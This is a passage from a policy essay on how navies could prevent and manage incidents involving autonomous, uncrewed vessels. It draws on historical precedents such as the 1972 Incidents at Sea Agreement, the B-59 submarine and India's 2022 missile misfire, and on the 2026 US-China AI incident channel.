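| Markings and lights | The captain knows that nobody is aboard | They don't tell him whether the software may fire |
| Areas closed to autonomous weapons | The two never meet | The vessel's software has its position wrong |

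A vessel that is lost can still follow distance rules, because it can measure its distance from the frigate with its own radar. But the distance set by the rule has to reflect speed. Two nautical miles gives a captain four minutes' warning of a 30-knot vessel but 15 seconds' warning of a 480-knot aircraft.

Closed areas are politically difficult to agree on because incidents are often most likely in waters whose ownership governments dispute. CNAS warns that a state may fear weakening its claim if it agrees to keep forces out. Agreement is easier where both sides already accept that a dispute exists and have some arrangement for avoiding clashes.

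A vessel's markings could be paint, flags, lights or a radio broadcast. It is easy to mark a vessel as uncrewed but much harder to mark its level of autonomy, because many vessels switch between modes and their own operators are sometimes wrong about which one is active. CNAS points out that a signal the other side trusts but misunderstands could be at least as dangerous as no signal. Marking a vessel only as uncrewed seems the safest choice, though even this may tempt a captain to board it or shoot at it.

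Advance notice can also mislead. If the fleet has announced a patrol ten miles to the west and the vessel appears beside the frigate instead, the frigate's captain may think the breach is deliberate. The fleet should state in the notice what the vessel will do if it loses contact, so that a captain who meets it in the wrong place knows what to expect.

### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships often shadowed and harassed each other at close range, and in May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet ships on two consecutive days in the Sea of Japan. Five years later the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement. It requires ships to keep clear of each other's formations, use international signals when manoeuvring close together, and stay far enough from ships they are watching to avoid endangering or embarrassing them. Crews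 may not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships. Each side gives notice, normally three to five days ahead, of actions that could endanger ships or aircraft. Naval attachés exchange information about incidents, and officers from both navies meet every year to review them.

The 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement sets no minimum distance between ships. Soviet negotiators wanted one, but the Americans resisted, so the text leaves the judgment to captains. Experienced officers have some idea of how close they can come without hampering another ship. Navies that want such rules to govern software will have to agree on specific distances, because programmers need a number.

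The text also assumes that people are aboard. It defines aircraft as "manned" military craft, which excludes drones, and a warship as a ship with a crew under naval discipline. Some American naval lawyers argue that a crew operating the ship from shore can meet this definition, but a rival doesn't have to agree. The gap mattered little in 1972, but encounters now involve drones. In March 2023 a Russian fighter dumped fuel on an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea and, according to the United States, struck its propeller. Russia denied any contact. The drone's operators had to bring it down in the sea, and the two defence ministers spoke by telephone the next day. Neither side retaliated, which fits the wargame evidence that losing a drone creates less pressure to respond than losing a crew.

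### The Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea

Twenty-one navies with forces in the Pacific, including those of the United States, China and Japan, adopted the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea (CUES) at Qingdao in April 2014. It gives captains a shared set of radio phrases and signals, along with advice on safe speed and distance. It also lists aiming fire-control radar at others as something a prudent commander avoids, which is directly relevant to the patrol vessel's first mistake. But CUES is voluntary, doesn't cover coast guards or fishing militias, and has no provisions for vessels run by software.

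A dispute in December 2018 shows how a radar warning can go wrong even between two navies that have accepted CUES. Japan accused a South Korean destroyer of aiming fire-control radar at a Japanese patrol plane. South Korea replied that the destroyer had been searching for a fishing boat in distress and had not aimed that radar at the plane, and accused the plane of flying dangerously low. The plane's crew had radioed to ask what the destroyer was doing, but South Korean officials said the call was too faint to understand. Nobody fired, but the two governments, both American allies, argued for more than five years before agreeing on steps to prevent a repeat. If the destroyer had been uncrewed and its log unreliable, they would have had even less evidence to settle the dispute.

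### What the record of incidents shows

American officials estimated that serious incidents with Soviet ships fell from more than 100 a year in the late 1960s to around 40 a year by the early 1980s. The fall is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the 1972 agreement caused it, because relations between the two countries also changed over those years and nobody could observe how the same fleets would have behaved without an agreement. The yearly meetings probably helped, since officers could complain about a particular captain without involving ministers.

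The agreement's rules on safe manoeuvring could not settle disputes over where ships had the right to sail. In February 1988, Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships that were sailing through Black Sea waters claimed by the Soviet Union.

China and the United States have had a military maritime consultation agreement since 1998 and detailed rules for air and sea encounters since 2014, but CNAS notes that incidents continued. In 2018 a Chinese destroyer passed within about 45 yards of the American destroyer *Decatur* near a disputed reef. The Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023, more than in the previous decade. A captain who approaches on purpose understands the rules, so these cases provide little evidence about whether signals prevent misunderstandings.

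A narrow rule can apparently survive after the wider relationship between two countries has broken down. Agreements between India and China did not prevent deadly fighting on their border in 2020, but soldiers mostly kept to an agreed restriction on firearms and fought with clubs and stones. CNAS thinks this norm probably reduced deaths.

### B-59 and the signal that did not arrive

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships hunted down the Soviet submarine B-59 in the Atlantic and dropped practice depth charges and hand grenades around it to signal it to surface. Washington had sent Moscow a description of the signal, which combined small explosive charges with sonar. The Soviet government never acknowledged the message, and Soviet submarine officers later said that it had not reached them. B-59's crew had no contact with Moscow, the air was hot and foul, and the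 explosions sounded like an attack. The Americans did not know that the submarine carried a nuclear torpedo.

Witnesses differ about what happened next. Vadim Orlov, who led a radio-intercept team aboard, recalled that Captain Valentin Savitsky thought war might have begun and ordered the crew to ready the nuclear torpedo. In Orlov's account, Savitsky decided to surface after talking to the political officer and to Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff. Orlov was unsure whether Arkhipov calmed Savitsky or Savitsky calmed himself. Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine on the same mission, doubted that Savitsky ever gave such an order.

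In other accounts, the greatest danger came after B-59 had surfaced. Arkhipov described American aircraft passing low overhead and firing bursts near the submarine. Gary Slaughter, an officer on the American destroyer *Cony*, remembered an aircraft dropping flares to take photographs, and B-59 turning as if to aim its torpedo tubes at his ship. Slaughter apologised by signal lamp on his captain's orders, and the submarine turned away.

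The popular story that one man's veto prevented nuclear war is therefore less certain than it sounds. There is much stronger evidence that the agreed signal failed. Washington had chosen a signal and described it to Moscow, but the description did not reach the submarine. The apology by lamp, if Slaughter remembered it correctly, worked because it went directly to the people who were alarmed.

### The Norwegian rocket

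On 25 January 1995, scientists launched a rocket from northern Norway to study the northern lights. Weeks earlier, Norway had told about 30 countries, including Russia, about the launch, but the notice reportedly never reached the crews of Russia's early-warning radars. To them, the rocket looked as if it might be a missile from an American submarine. The alert reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Russian officers concluded within minutes that the rocket was not heading for Russia.

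Some specialists think later accounts of the 1995 Norwegian rocket incident exaggerate the danger, since a single rocket in peacetime was a weak sign of attack and Yeltsin may have had political reasons to dramatise it. The incident still shows that a government can receive a correct and timely notice and fail to pass it to the people who need it.

Suppose a notice passes through an embassy, a foreign ministry, a defence staff and a regional headquarters before it reaches a radar crew or a ship. If each of the four offices has a 90% chance of forwarding it in time, the notice has only a 66% chance of arriving in time. The sender can improve these odds by asking for a receipt from the unit itself, or at least from its headquarters. A rival may not want to reveal which units are where, but it can confirm that every unit in an area has the notice without listing them. Navies can also rehearse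 by sending a harmless notice and timing how long it takes to reach a ship.

For the patrol vessel, the main signal should be a broadcast that the frigate's captain can receive directly, and notice between capitals should only supplement it. The broadcast has to work when the satellite link is down. It should also take several forms, such as voice, lights and an entry on the automatic identification system that ships use to avoid collisions, because the captain may be jamming one of them.

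### The first hour after a mistaken shot

If all of this fails and the patrol vessel shoots down the patrol plane, the fleet's first task is to stop further fire. If the vessel's limits allow only one shot, it will already have locked its weapons. The fleet should also lock the autonomous modes of every vessel with the same software. An opponent who learned how to provoke a mistake could use this to disarm the whole group, but weapons that people control directly can stay ready.

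The next task is to preserve the record before anyone restarts or updates the software. The record should include raw sensor data, the vessel's calculated position, its software version, and every message with its times of observation and arrival. The frigate may sink the vessel within minutes, so the record must be able to survive the sinking. Many merchant ships carry a data recorder that floats free if the ship goes down, and an uncrewed warship could carry a similar one that stores encrypted data.

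The officer who reports an incident to command should separate what people know from what they suspect, and give the time of each fact. First accounts are often wrong. In 1988, the Pentagon initially announced that the *Vincennes* had shot down an Iranian F-14, when the aircraft was a passenger airliner. If an early guess about the cause reaches the other government as a fact, a later correction may look like a lie.

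The other side needs a message within minutes, before its leaders decide how to respond. The message could say that an uncrewed vessel fired one missile at a stated time and place, that the fleet has locked its weapons, that the cause is unknown, and that rescuers can approach safely. A duty officer should have authority to send this without waiting for a minister, first to the frigate by radio and then through the naval hotline and the embassy. The message should not say that nobody ordered the shot until the fleet has checked. It should express regret for any deaths, but it does not have to accept legal blame.

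The investigation can take months. The other side will find it more convincing if investigators from outside the fleet lead it and publish their findings, and more convincing still if the victims' government can question witnesses. Such access is difficult to arrange even between countries with working relations. After an Iraqi aircraft hit the USS *Stark* in 1987, Iraq apologised and received American investigators in Baghdad but did not let them interview the pilot.

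### India's missile in Pakistan

On the evening of 9 March 2022, India accidentally fired a missile into Pakistan, a rival that also has nuclear weapons. Pakistan's military said the missile flew 124 kilometres inside the country and crashed near Mian Channu less than seven minutes after launch. It damaged some property but killed nobody. India did not name the type, though most reports identified it as an unarmed BrahMos cruise missile.

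| Date in 2022 | What the governments said | Channel |
|---|---|---|
| 10 March | Pakistan announced that a high-speed object had come from India and demanded an explanation | News conference |
| 11 March | Pakistan protested to India's senior diplomat in Islamabad | Diplomatic meeting |
| 11 March | India blamed a "technical malfunction" during routine maintenance, called the launch deeply regrettable and ordered an inquiry | Public statement |
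| 15 March | India's defence minister repeated that the launch was accidental and promised to correct any faults | Parliament |
| 23 August | India dismissed three air force officers for departing from standard procedures | Public statement |

India took about two days to publicly explain its accidental missile launch. Pakistan complained that India had not told it immediately, and Bloomberg reported that India had not used the hotline between the two armies. According to the same report, Indian air force officers had hurried to shut down their missile systems to prevent another launch. India seems to have secured its own systems promptly but told Pakistan much too late.

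India's explanation of the cause also changed. It first cited a technical malfunction, but its inquiry blamed people. In a later court case, the air force said that the crew had left the missiles' combat connectors plugged in. This change in explanation is a good reason to leave the cause open in a first message.

Several facts probably explain why the launch did not escalate, but India's late disclosure is not one of them. Pakistan had tracked the missile from its launch and saw one object, with no other sign of attack. The two countries were not in a crisis that week, and nobody died. Bloomberg reported that Pakistan had prepared to fire a similar missile in return but held back because its first assessment suggested that something was wrong. If that is true, an officer's or a leader's doubt prevented a retaliatory launch that an Indian telephone call should have prevented.

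The episode is better evidence about escalation than most accidents because the weapon crossed a border between two nuclear-armed rivals. But a similar accident in worse conditions could end differently. When India and Pakistan fought for four days with missiles and drones in May 2025, Pakistan could hardly have assumed that an incoming cruise missile was an accident. The missile's flight in the earlier case also ended by itself, whereas an autonomous vessel that stayed in the area after a mistaken shot would keep the other side afraid of another.

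### The proposed Autonomous Incidents Agreement

CNAS suggested in 2021 that governments adapt the 1972 agreement to autonomous systems at sea and in the air. An "international autonomous incidents agreement" would set rules for how these systems behave near each other, have governments share information about deployments in disputed areas, and give militaries a way to consult, possibly including a hotline. CNAS offered this as an idea to examine, and no group of governments seems to have adopted such an agreement.

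Besides the 1972 agreement, the proposal draws on prize law, the old European rules about which ships a warship or privateer could seize and how it had to treat their crews. Warships and privateers were also beyond their governments' reach for months. Prize law worked while captains had reasons to follow it, but submarines undermined it in the First World War because surfacing to warn a merchant ship exposed them to attack. An uncrewed vessel faces a similar choice once fighting starts, since broadcasting its presence makes it a target. The proposed agreement therefore suits peacetime and crises much better than war, where accidental and inadvertent escalation can do the most harm.

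If talks fail, a government could announce how its systems will behave. One example in the proposal is a vessel that never fires first but always fires back. If everyone adopted this rule and every vessel followed it, none would start a fight. However, two vessels following the rule could still fight if one mistook a flare for a missile. A Patriot battery made a similar mistake in 2003, when a false track led it to launch at a missile that did not exist. Promising that an uncrewed patrol vessel will leave rather than return fire is safer, although it deters less.

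To help in the invented encounter, an agreement would have to explicitly cover uncrewed vessels whatever their legal status, set distances in numbers, ban the use of weapons radar as a warning, and define one signal for a vessel that has lost contact. A fleet could test its compliance in a simulator, and the other side could observe that compliance at sea, without either needing to see the other's code.

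### The US–China channel for AI incidents

The United States and China announced a channel for AI incidents in September 2026, after a summit in Washington between President Trump and President Xi. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both countries' accounts, which agree on the main point but use different words.

| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
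| What the channel covers | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |

"Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, the US and Chinese leaders agreed to use the term, but China's State Council used "AI" in its statement, as did Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The larger problem is that neither account defines an incident.

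Specialists interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* mostly had civilian cases in mind. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested that an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country could trigger its use, and Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution mentioned an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo said each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. A mistaken shot by an uncrewed vessel might count as an AI incident, a naval incident or both.

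In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the US-China AI talks were meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that the two sides had agreed on a direct channel for serious incidents, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But a week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported that the next talks would take place on 27 November, but there seems to be no public confirmation that they did. By December, the status of both the talks and the channel was unclear, according to Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. It cites Gong Ke, head of a Chinese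 institute for AI strategy, as urging the two sides to align their definitions of an AI accident and decide which accidents they must report.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should be involved in any military decision AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports both his account and Xinhua's, which says Xi called on both countries to keep AI under human control but doesn't mention military decisions. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, the understanding does not appear in any written statement from the talks. An officer setting limits for a patrol vessel can't rely on it, particularly since nobody has said which actions are "major".

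The US Treasury secretary and a Chinese vice-premier lead the AI talks as part of a trade framework. Communication about a naval accident would more naturally go through the two militaries, whose contacts have been more regular. Their officers met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November and reviewed how both sides had followed the rules for air and sea encounters, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). A separate group on crisis communication met in Washington earlier that month. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* reports that the two governments said in September they would speed up work on a memorandum on crisis communication.

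These military channels have failed before, usually for political reasons. Beijing suspended a hotline in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The two sides agreed in November 2023 to restore it, but have used it little. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A government may refuse calls to show anger, which makes a hotline least dependable during the kind of crisis it exists for. Routine use might help, since an officer who takes weekly calls about ordinary matters is more likely to answer an urgent one. Radio contact between ships also matters, because captains can still answer each other when a minister refuses calls.

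### "The machine did it"

A government could order a hostile act and then blame the software. It might send armed vessels into a rival's waters to see how the rival reacts, and call each incursion a navigation fault. An agreement that treats accidents leniently would make this excuse more useful.

The Chinese balloon shows how hard it is to judge a claim that an incursion was accidental. China said the balloon was a civilian airship that the wind had blown off course over the United States. American officials said it was a surveillance craft, though some later believed that the wind had carried it off its planned route. If so, China's explanation was partly true, but the United States shot the balloon down anyway.

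A state is responsible for what its armed forces' weapons do, so an agreement can require it to pay compensation and fix the problem whether or not anyone intended the act. Claiming that the act was unintended then saves the state little money, but it may still prevent retaliation, so the other side needs some way to check the claim.

A government that says its vessel strayed by accident is more convincing if it takes its whole fleet of similar vessels out of service, hands over times and positions that the other side can check against its own radar, and admits foreign investigators. A government using a false excuse would prefer to avoid these steps. Repeated incidents also make the excuse less believable. If a type of vessel strays by accident about once a year, three independent accidents in one month would happen only about once in 11,000 months. A shared software fault could cause all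 three, but then the owner should have taken the vessels out of service after the first. Either way, the rival can justify a firm response without having to prove intent.

Dismissing every claim of malfunction as a lie may be more dangerous than believing claims too readily, because a state that honestly reports an accident then can't convince its rival that the act wasn't deliberate. The frigate's government would do better to hold further fire while it checks the claim, as long as the vessel has stopped shooting and is moving away.

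### What disclosure gives away

Navies also object that explaining a mistake reveals how their systems work. An opponent could learn from a detailed log how far the vessel's sensors reach, which signals make it classify an aircraft as hostile and how to trick it. Even the broadcast that a vessel has lost contact lets an opponent know that its jamming worked. Triolo told VOA that the US–China channel's durability will depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information.

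The side that fired can share most of the information needed to prevent escalation in the first hour without revealing secrets. The other side already knows that its plane is missing, and its own radar probably recorded where the missile came from. It needs to learn that the shot was a mistake and that no more are coming, which can be said without revealing how the classifier works. Technical details can wait for the investigation, where a neutral expert could examine the log and report only whether it supports the firing side's account.

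Governments face a harder choice about how open to be about testing. CNAS suggests that they describe how they test military AI without revealing what each system can do, but it accepts that good advice could help a rival build more effective weapons. Sharing the advice makes sense if a rival's vessel that fires by mistake is a greater danger than one that works well. Navies whose ships often meet in peacetime have more reason to fear an accidental firing.

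Before the vessel sails, a navy can decide which parts of the log it would release at once, which it would show only to investigators and which it would never release. If it withholds the times of sensor readings and weapon commands from everyone, it will have no quick way to support its claim that the shot was an accident.
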